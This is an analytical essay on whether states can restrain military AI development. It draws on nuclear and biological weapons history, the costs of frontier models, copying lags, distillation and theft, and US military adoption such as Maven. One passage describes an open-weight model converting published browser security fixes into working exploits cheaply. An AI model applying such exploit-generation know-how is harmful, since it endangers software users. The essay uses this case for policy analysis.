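Navies needed decades to learn carrier warfare, but an air force could deliver an atomic bomb with bombers, bases and crews much like those it already had. In 1945 the Americans did this with one specially trained unit and modified B-29s. According to Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, Swedish officers who wanted nuclear weapons in the 1950s expected two Saab aircraft, the Lansen and the Draken, to carry them, though both would have needed more technical work.

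The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons was money. The American wartime project cost about $2 billion at the time, and most of that paid for the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Horowitz (2017), in *How Surprising Is North Korea's Nuclear Success?*, adds that nuclear weapons have no readily adaptable commercial version, so no civilian customers share the cost. This is why he classes them as an innovation that costs a great deal and requires little organizational change.

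A large arsenal does require reorganization. Missile submarines, warning radars and secure command systems created new careers and, in the Soviet Union, a whole new service. But a state can delay this, because even a few crude bombs change how its enemies treat it.

### Old bombs keep their value

Horowitz argues that nuclear weapons are the only military technology whose most primitive version still has significant effects. If North Korea had spent 40 years building the equivalent of HMS *Furious*, a British aircraft carrier from 1917, the ship would be an easy target. North Korea instead spent those years building bombs with 1940s technology and missiles with 1950s technology, which have changed the balance of power in its region.

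Spending on such a weapon accumulates. A poor government that spends $200 million a year for 40 years ends up with $8 billion worth of plant and knowledge if nothing it buys goes out of date. If everything goes out of date after ten years, it never has more than $2 billion worth.

Frontier AI models go out of date within months, although engineers' experience lasts longer. A poor state therefore can't save up for frontier AI as North Korea saved up for the bomb. The short life of these models also hurts a state that holds back. A nuclear power can rely on warheads designed decades ago, but a military that stops at this year's models may not be able to rely on them for long.

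### How many states tried

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Fourteen explored one without launching it, seven launched one but never obtained weapons they could deliver, and ten obtained them. South Africa dismantled its six weapons in 1989, and the other nine states still have theirs.

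Around the time of India's 1974 nuclear test, the CIA thought ten other countries had the potential and the incentives to build nuclear weapons, according to an essay on the history site Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built them.

Horowitz's book suggested that the bomb would spread more easily with time, because the cost of adopting it would fall as information circulated and more scientists gained nuclear experience. The review in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes him as saying that this had already "opened the door to new adopters".

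In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, however, Hymans (2013) found that all seven dedicated nuclear weapons projects that governments launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects had succeeded by 2013, and those took about seventeen years. If the starting date had no bearing on success, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successful ones would be about 0.6%.

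Hymans blames the slowdown on leaders who meddled in technical work. China finished in nine years, three ahead of schedule, because General Nie Rongzhen valued his scientists' expertise above their political loyalty. Hymans believes that under a merely competent manager, the project would have run into the Cultural Revolution and stalled, as China's nuclear submarine project did. He doesn't give most of the credit for the slowdown to inspections and export controls, because they were weak until the early 1990s. Poverty doesn't explain it either. Average income per head at the start was $3,773 in the countries that built the bomb and $5,520 in those that failed. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and made no highly enriched uranium.

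Hymans therefore doubts the common estimate that more than forty states could build a bomb within a few years. His argument also implies that Horowitz's "little organizational change" applies to the air force that drops the bomb, but not to the laboratories that design it. With AI, a firm usually builds the system and a military absorbs it, so a rival could be good at one and bad at the other.

### What the statistics test

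Horowitz tested his account of nuclear weapons with a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here the event is getting the bomb. In the most common form of the method, the chance that a state gets it in year t, if it hasn't yet done so, is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The term h₀(t) is a baseline chance that all states share, and each x is a feature of the state, such as its industrial capacity. If b for industrial capacity were 0.7, one more unit of capacity would roughly double the yearly chance, since e^0.7 is about 2. Adoption-capacity theory predicts a positive b because only states with a lot of industry can afford an expensive innovation, and Horowitz found that industrial capacity was critical.

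He later admitted that he had not anticipated North Korea's success. Ten acquisitions are also very few to learn from. Across roughly 150 states and 70 years, that is about one acquisition per thousand state-years, so a single unexpected case can change the conclusions considerably.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) separates the opportunity to build nuclear weapons from the willingness to do so. It measures opportunity partly with an index of a country's latent ability to make them, based on factors such as uranium deposits, electricity output and trained engineers. It then examines which states have a weapons programme and which of those states end up with weapons.

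Jo and Gartzke found that security worries and technological ability helped explain which states had a nuclear weapons programme, while security worries, economic strength and domestic politics helped explain which states got the weapon. States that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, were less likely to start a programme. But they did not find that the treaty had slowed the spread of the bomb worldwide. The states that signed may have been those that didn't want nuclear weapons anyway.

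The ability to build a weapon does not by itself lead a state to start a programme. The early studies did not settle what removes a state's desire for one. In a 2014 review of later research, Gartzke and Kroenig reported that a security guarantee from another state reduces the incentive to build a bomb.

### Why a state with an ally may not want the bomb

Debs and Monteiro (2016) theorise in *Nuclear Politics* that a state wants the bomb if the security it would gain is worth more than the programme costs. In their theory, the state gets the chance to build one if its enemies would lose more by attacking the programme than by letting it finish.

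Suppose the bomb would be worth 50 to a state and cost 30, so the state wants it. Its enemy would lose 40 if the state succeeded. If the enemy would lose only 25 by attacking to prevent this, it attacks or credibly threatens to, and the programme stops. If the state is strong enough that the enemy would lose 60 by attacking, the state can go ahead. Weak states therefore have the most to gain from the bomb and the least chance of getting it. If a reliable ally's protection cuts the value of the bomb from 50 to 20, the state no longer wants to spend 30 on it.

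Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan vowed that if India got nuclear weapons, "Pakistan will eat grass", according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Why Nations Don't Want Nuclear Weapons* (2026). But Debs and Monteiro quote him as saying in 1974 that Pakistan, which went on to build the bomb, would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms.

### Sweden, West Germany and Japan

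Sweden came close to building nuclear weapons. Its defence research agency began studying the bomb within weeks of Hiroshima and later designed a programme for 100 tactical weapons, meant for use against an invading army. Civilian reactors were to supply the plutonium. When Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, it still lacked a reprocessing plant and a secure supply of heavy water, but it had most of the other things the programme needed.

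Jonter gives several reasons why Sweden stopped pursuing a nuclear bomb. Public support for the bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, after a long campaign in which women in the governing Social Democratic Party played a leading part. The army and navy feared that the air force would take the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, put off the decision for years while his own opinion changed.

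The United States made it easier for Sweden to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. It cut the price of enriched uranium at the end of the 1950s, which made it cheaper for Sweden to buy light-water reactors than to run its own heavy-water ones. Fuel from light-water reactors is a poorer source of bomb material, and buyers of American uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons. Sweden was also coming to rely on American missiles. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided that the United States should be ready to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but Swedish commanders seem to have concluded that the American nuclear umbrella covered them.

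West Germany had a much more explicit guarantee. It promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and joined NATO the next year. The United States stationed large forces there, so a president who abandoned West Germany would also have abandoned American troops. The United States also kept nuclear weapons in the country and trained German crews to deliver some of them in a war.

In his book on American alliances, Alexander Lanoszka argues that such troops matter more than threats, that an alliance may not stop an ally from seeking the bomb, and that it is easier to prevent a programme than to end one. Where a programme already exists, he thinks an ally's economic and technological dependence works better than coercion (van Hooft 2020, *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka’s Atomic Assurance*). Sweden was not an American ally during the Cold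 War, but its dependence on American fuel and missiles had much the same effect.

Japan relies on its treaty with the United States, and its governments have promised since 1967 not to make, possess or admit nuclear weapons. It also has a large nuclear industry and eight or nine tonnes of separated plutonium on its soil, enough for about a thousand bombs at eight kilograms each, although reactor plutonium is awkward to use in weapons. Being able to build a bomb has some deterrent value by itself, as *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues. In 1977, for instance, a Yugoslav general publicly pointed to his country's research capacity to warn potential attackers.

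### What it cost them

Nobody attacked Sweden, West Germany or Japan, and all three grew rich. But they lost independence, since each had to worry about what Washington would do in a crisis. Sweden eventually wanted more than unspoken American protection and joined NATO in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Ukraine's experience worries people who favour restraint. In the 1990s it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for economic and security assistance, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up only the materials for a working arsenal. But the written assurances it received were weaker protection than the American army stationed in West Germany.

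The peaceful record of the other abstainers is therefore weak evidence that giving up a weapon is safe, since many gave it up because they were already protected. Where persuasion failed, the United States was prepared to use force. Debs and Monteiro list American plans or threats to strike the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean programmes, as well as the invasion of Iraq. That coercion helped keep the number of nuclear states small, and a government that unilaterally stops developing AI can't assume that anyone will coerce its rivals into stopping too.

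### Could an ally provide an AI umbrella?

Extending a nuclear umbrella takes few additional resources because it protects mainly by threat. The United States can deter an attack on Japan with warheads that it already has and hopes never to use. Most military AI, by contrast, has to be used every day to be useful. If an ally promised to search Japanese networks for intruders only after a war started, the search would come too late to keep them out.

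An AI version of the nuclear umbrella would have to be a service. The protector could use its models to analyse the ally's intelligence, repair flaws in the ally's software and supply targeting systems. Each new ally would require little new software but more computing power. In a quarrel, the protector could cut off the service, and it would be more tempted to do that than to abandon an ally to invasion. Data centres and staff on the ally's soil might make the promise more believable, as troops did in West Germany, though no government has yet tested this in a serious crisis.

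An ally's nuclear guarantee still offers some protection against a state with advanced AI. If the ally would answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, the invader's AI doesn't make the invasion much safer. The guarantee is far less useful against spying, theft and sabotage, because nobody would believe a nuclear threat over a stolen database. The American bargain over reactor fuel may be easier to copy than the nuclear guarantee. A state with many advanced chips could sell cheap access to countries that agreed not to use it for certain weapons.

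The United States has no such protector, so if it holds back, it has to find a substitute among its own weapons, as it did in 1969.

### The American decision on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, which deliberately spread disease, and would destroy its stocks and continue only defensive research. In February 1970 he extended this policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He acted without any promise from the Soviet Union, so this was unilateral restraint by a leading military power.

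The American biological weapons programme had shown promise in trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, which suggested that a few aircraft could spread germs across a very large area. But germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and Nixon's officials believed that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a germ attack. Some advisers also warned that American research would teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. Since the United States already had nuclear weapons, it had an interest in keeping cheaper alternatives rare.

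In April 1972 the two superpowers and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its programme. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as civilian pharmaceutical research centres, to work alongside the military's own laboratories. Together they employed tens of thousands of people and made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

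In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments did not learn how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

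Those who say that rivals will build a weapon anyway were right about the Soviet Union, even though it had signed a treaty. Judging whether the United States was overtaken in a way that mattered requires going through the conditions for overtaking in order.

The Soviet Union clearly wanted biological weapons, could pay for them, and built an organization that could make them in quantity. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described preparations to load germs onto long-range missiles. It is harder to say whether Soviet forces could have fought with these weapons, because they never tried.

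The Soviet biological weapons programme brought no military advantage. The Soviet Union denied having the weapons, so they couldn't deter anyone or win concessions. Using them against the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation, and they are not known to have decided the outcome of any crisis. The Soviet lead outlived the Soviet Union in some form, since the US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive biological programme. But this long lead did the United States little harm because it brought no advantage.

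That verdict depends on there having been no great war. In such a war, Soviet biological weapons could have killed huge numbers of Americans, who grew more vulnerable to smallpox after the United States ended routine vaccination in 1972. The verdict also depends on the American nuclear arsenal, because a country without one would have taken a bigger risk by following Nixon's example.

American restraint does not seem to have changed Soviet minds, partly because some Soviet officials doubted that it was real. The diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff has written that American intelligence increased their doubts by using a double agent to suggest to Moscow that a secret programme was continuing.

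### Traces and civilian uses

Nuclear programmes are fairly easy to detect. Uranium sales are monitored, the makers of specialized parts check their customers, and satellites may spot reactors and centrifuge plants, as Lawyers, Guns & Money notes. Debs and Monteiro found no case of a state that faced a credible threat of attack and still got the bomb by hiding its programme until the end. But inspectors and Western intelligence missed Iraq's large project until 1991. Biological programmes are much harder to detect, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax.

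AI falls between nuclear and biological weapons in how easily it can be hidden, because the data centres that train a frontier model are hard to conceal but a finished model can be used in secret. Other countries might therefore notice if a rival broke a promise to stop training larger models, but a secret targeting programme could run for years before a defector like Pasechnik revealed it.

The greater difference is in civilian value. A state that gave up the bomb could keep nuclear power, and civilian nuclear programmes rarely led to weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2022) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. They had more technical ability, but others could more easily notice a secret weapons effort, and sanctions could hurt them more. However, Gartzke and Kroenig cite work by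 Brown and Kaplow showing that technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, makes the spread of weapons more likely.

Sweden could replace its heavy-water reactors with light-water ones and still generate electricity. Nobody has found a similar substitute for frontier AI, because the model that writes a company's software can also look for vulnerabilities in an enemy's. A country that refused to train such models would give up far more than Sweden did, and its firms would lose business to foreign competitors every year. If it kept the models and ruled out only certain military uses, it would lose much less, but its rivals would find the promise very hard to check.

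## What frontier AI costs and how quickly it is copied

Adoption-capacity theory starts with what an innovation costs, and the cost of frontier AI depends on how a government obtains it. Training frontier models costs tens of billions of dollars a year. Buying access to someone else's model costs perhaps a few hundred million. A government that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers can start for less than a million.

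### Training a model

People usually quote the price of one training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which show that the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4 in 2023. In an earlier study, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The study found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, research staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%.

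The cost of a model's final training run excludes most of the spending on research computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of it went on the final training runs for the models it released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

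Spending has grown sharply since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. That quarter's spending exceeded the total for the first half of 2026, which the company's filing for its stock-market listing puts at $8.945 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At least part of this money pays for answering customers' requests rather than for training.

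Those customers also cover much of the cost. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter but still made an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A defence ministry that trained its own frontier model would have no such income. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

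Private investors supply most of the remaining money. They put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies will invest nearly $700 billion this year. The American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

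Building a frontier model takes chips as well as money. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they had only marginal shares of the large AI clusters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. It also counts 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from France, Britain and Canada.

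### Licensing one, or running one at home

A government that licenses a model pays for use, and the developer bears the cost of training. The Pentagon's awards to four American developers, each capped at $200 million, give a rough idea of what a very large customer might spend at first, though the awards also cover prototypes.

Public prices suggest that ordinary office use costs less. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, charges $3 for every million tokens (fragments of words) sent to its Kimi K3 model and $15 for every million the model returns, according to Thunder Compute, a firm that rents out chips. If 50,000 staff officers each sent a million tokens and received 100,000 every working day, the use would cost $4.50 per officer per day, or about $56 million for the whole staff over 250 days. A model installed on classified servers would cost more, and the developer could still withdraw it.

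Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model. Moonshot published its 2.8 trillion parameters on 29 July 2026, in files totalling about 1.56 terabytes, according to Featherless, a company that hosts such models. No single chip has enough memory for them, but eight of Nvidia's B300 chips together have about 2.3 terabytes. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $50,000 apiece, eight would cost $400,000, and if the rest of the machine cost as much again, the total would be $800,000. One machine can serve only a limited number of people at once, so an army would need many. Smaller open models run on older chips that Thunder Compute rents out from $1.09 an hour.

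### Which states can afford what

The table compares costs with military spending in 2025, using the standard estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). It uses Singapore as the smaller state because Horowitz named it in 2018 as a country that might lead in military AI or follow quickly.

| Cost | United States ($954bn) | China (about $336bn) | France ($68bn) | Singapore ($17.4bn) |
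|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute at its late-2026 rate, $40bn a year | 4.2% | 12% | 59% | 230% |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2024, $5bn | 0.5% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 29% |
| Research compute of Z.ai, a Chinese follower, over a year, $216m | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Licences worth one full Pentagon award, $200m | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| A hundred servers for Kimi K3 at $1m each, $100m | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.6% |

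Only the United States and China could pay for a frontier developer without severely damaging their defence budgets. The United States does not need to, because its firms cover their own costs or raise money from investors. For China, getting the chips would be harder than raising $40 billion.

France would have to give up more than half its defence budget to match Anthropic's spending. It could easily afford what Z.ai spent, and it has its own model developer, Mistral, so its realistic choice is to follow some distance behind. Singapore could also afford what Z.ai spent, though that figure covers only rented computers, not salaries. Singapore might therefore be a fast follower, as Horowitz hoped, but it will not lead. Segal warns that if models start to improve their successors, the gap could grow too wide for middle powers ever to close.

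Any state can license a model if a developer will sell to it, and almost any state can run an open model. Some armed groups could run the smaller open models. Connecting a model to radars and weapons also takes engineers, who may be harder to find than the money.

### How far behind the followers are

On an index that combines many tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

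In 2026 the performance gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, had put it at 10–15% over the previous year, and it fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), which quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the American lead "narrow and fragile". By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. But in late November Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might push Chinese models back to as much as nine months behind.

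Most Chinese laboratories publish their models, so the lag of open-weight models is a close proxy for the Chinese lag. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months on average for the first part of 2026, up from about three in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not published. It also finds that the gap had been growing since January 2025. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private results are probably closer to the truth. Judging by all these figures, the best model a Chinese or open-weight developer offers roughly matches what American firms sold four to ten months earlier.

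### Why 2.7% is not a military gap

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a much smaller number from the Stanford survey. On the Arena leaderboard, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023. Elbaum treats the shrinking lead as a threat to the US military, which builds on American models.

On Arena, people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes become scores that work like chess ratings. A model that is d points ahead should win a vote with probability

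P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Leading models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and the better model wins about 56% of the time. A 17% gap would be 255 points, with a win rate of about 81%. Voters used to see an obvious difference between the models and now hardly see one.

A small percentage gap can represent a lot of progress. Open models lagged the frontier by four months on Epoch's index, or eight points. That is only about 5% of GPT-5's score of 150, but it is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

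The votes also compare chat answers, so a general can't use them to judge whether a model can find a flaw in an air-defence network. On tests of cyber skill, the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Leaderboards also mostly rank models that the public can use. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside AI firms and to get new models for its exclusive use before their release. If that happened, the military gap would be longer than the public one by the number of weeks the firms agreed to delay release.

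Leaderboards also don't measure how much AI a country can run. Scharre argued that a military needs a great deal of compute to use AI throughout its forces, and the United States has far more than China. But armed forces may need less than he suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model as agents at once. With only a twentieth of those chips, China could run between 1.7 and 8.6 million, compared with about two million people in the PLA. Chinese companies would compete for the same chips, but the government can give the military priority. The chip shortage probably hurts China's economy and the training of its next models more than its current military use of AI.

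Elbaum himself calls access to frontier models necessary but not sufficient, because forces still have to integrate, test and deploy them. Two militaries with identical models could therefore be years apart in deploying them.

### What shortens the lead

Distillation needs only a strong model's outputs, so keeping the parameters secret does not prevent it. Elbaum gives the example of Stanford researchers who in 2023 spent $600 to get a model that followed instructions well, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the $600 covered only some 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and a short period of further training, because the researchers started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained. Distillation adds skills to a base model cheaply, but it does not remove the cost of training the base model.

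Copying now happens on a much larger scale. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic said that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models.

Followers also save money by knowing what works. If nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on exploration, a rival that somehow knew all the findings in advance could have reproduced the results for $500 million instead of $5 billion. Rivals pick up ideas from papers, rumours and the behaviour of the models, and sometimes just learning that something is possible helps.

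The saving shows up in the price of individual runs, which Denain and Wu estimate as

cost = operations / (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. On chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, run at a quarter of that speed in practice and rent for $2 an hour, Kimi K2 Thinking would have taken 4.7 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million, while GPT-5 would have cost about $148 million. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 145 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150.

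Denain and Wu looked for a second sign of this saving. A follower that can skip experiments should spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, against 9.6% for OpenAI, which fits that prediction. But Z.ai's was only 12.3%, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide margins of error.

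Theft would shorten the lead more than anything else. The files of Kimi K3 would fit on one portable drive, and a spy who copied a closed American model of similar size would have everything its developer spent billions to find, until the next model came out. There is much more public evidence of chip smuggling than of model theft. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China had.

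### What lengthens it

China smuggles chips because it cannot make enough good ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1% in 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. The limit is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories learn to make it. Over the same period, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte should grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times, which would give Nvidia about 99 times as much compute overall in 2028. Huawei hopes to get round the problem by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way will not arrive until 2030.

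Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Much of this lead depends on decisions in Washington. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

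American firms therefore lead by months in models and by years in compute. A pause in training could erase the lead in models in four to ten months, but it would not reduce the lead in compute as long as the United States kept its data centres and export controls. The country could lose its lead in models during a pause and still have several times as many chips as China when it resumed training. A state that sold its chips abroad while racing to train the next model would be giving up the more durable lead.

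### The argument from stealth fighters

Military hardware has been much harder to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that copying them no longer saves time or money, and that globalization, commercial parts and cyber-espionage do not make up for this. The paper therefore rejects the common belief that a rising state has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can copy what the leader paid to invent.

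*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* compares two cases, the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany from 1890 to 1915 and China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters. Germany had a dreadnought in service about three years after Britain did. China had far better access to foreign technology than Germany had, but still struggled to match the American fighters.

Complexity makes modern aircraft hard to copy because their parts depend on one another. A hotter engine is easier to detect, a new air intake changes how radar waves bounce off the body, and every sensor has to share power, cooling and software with the rest. A stolen drawing of a turbine blade shows its shape but not how to cast it so that it survives the heat. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, and at first flew with older engines than its designers wanted.

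Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article, and the same journal printed their reply with the Gillis' answer as *Correspondence* (2019). One difficulty for the Gillis' argument is that a rival can counter a weapon instead of copying it, as many navies did with carriers.

China's progress since then is another difficulty. In 2025 it tested prototypes of two next-generation fighters, the J-36 and J-50, and its H-20 stealth bomber became ready for first operations, according to SIPRI. Test flights show little about a fighter's engines, sensors or software, but China could not have flown these prototypes if it were unable to copy fighters.

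The dates support most of the Gillis' argument. The American B-2 reached the same stage in 1997, 28 years before the H-20. Copying had become slow, as they argued, but not impossible. A government that chooses restraint faces a much smaller risk of being overtaken if copying takes 12 or 28 years than if it takes seven months.

### Which parts behave like software

Military AI contains things that spread at both speeds.

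| Part of the system | How a rival gets it | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Downloads, distils or steals it | Months |
| Software that steers a cheap drone | Adapts small models and commercial parts | Months |
| Advanced AI chips | Builds a chip industry, or smuggles | Years, perhaps decades |
| Recordings of enemy submarines, radars and aircraft | Collects them with its own sensors, or steals them | Years |
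| Links to sensors, weapons and secure networks | Builds them for its own equipment | Years |
| The aircraft or ship that carries the system | Develops it, as China did the J-20 | A decade or more |

The model and the drone software can be copied like any other software, so nobody should expect to keep them exclusive for long. Chips are hard to copy, as stealth fighters are, because their makers depend on thousands of suppliers and on skills that no document records. Huawei's difficulties with chips look very much like the ones the Gillis described in aircraft engines.

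Distillation cannot supply sound recordings of the newest Chinese submarines, because public models were not trained on them. A navy that has followed those submarines for years can train a detector on its recordings, but a rival would have to collect its own over a similar period or steal the archive.

Copying the software links between military systems would be nearly useless, because software that passes targets from an American radar to an American missile will not work on Chinese equipment. Each military has to build its own links, and the time this takes depends on its engineers, its contracts and how willing its commanders are to share data. Most of the military value of AI comes only after this work is done, so a lead of a few months in models is usually outweighed by the years it takes to build the links.

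Cyber operations are the main exception, because an attacker can use a model almost as it comes. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six successive releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Anyone with a few servers can now do the same, so the defenders' advantage is limited to what they can repair in the six or seven months before an open model catches up with the best closed one. A state that stopped developing frontier models for cyber defence would lose that head start almost at once, long before it noticed any change in its tanks or ships.

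## How much AI the United States military can absorb

The United States has the strongest models, most of the world's AI compute and the largest defence budget, but its armed forces change slowly. In 2013 the Army began work on a replacement for its old fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run, and it settled on the new test in June 2025. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses this twelve-year process to warn against expecting AI to remake the Army quickly.

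Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who is now a research scholar at GovAI, identifies eight barriers that slow the adoption of autonomous drones. He draws on his service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He does not measure how much each barrier matters, and he acknowledges that drones are among the hardest uses of AI to field, so his conclusions apply less well to office software. In 2021 the Army named his own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its devotion to a drone programme on which he now thinks the Army wasted a decade.

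### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven is the clearest case of American forces absorbing AI. The current version, built by the data company Palantir, relied mainly on computer vision (software that recognizes objects in images) until Palantir added language models. According to an intelligence official whom Steckler cites, American forces used to process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

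The forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day. Computer vision alone could have processed three times that many, and the version with Claude about fifteen times as many. Aircraft, munitions and human approval probably limited the campaign more than the supply of targets did.

The faster system may have mattered more at the peak. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about as many as computer vision could process in a day. But planners pick many targets before a war begins, and the processing figures are round numbers from one official, so it is hard to say how much Claude added.

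Steckler agrees with Scharre that the campaign brought no strategic success, and adds that Maven made strikes faster and more numerous without changing how America fights. He compares the campaign with Vietnam, where the number of sorties and bombs was a poor measure of progress. Maven entered the force fairly easily for the reason Horowitz gave in 2018. It threatened nobody's status, because analysts still looked for targets and commanders still approved them.

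### The strike on the Minab school

During the campaign an airstrike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Steckler reports that it killed more than 175 children and teachers, while Newsweek reports about 120 children killed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

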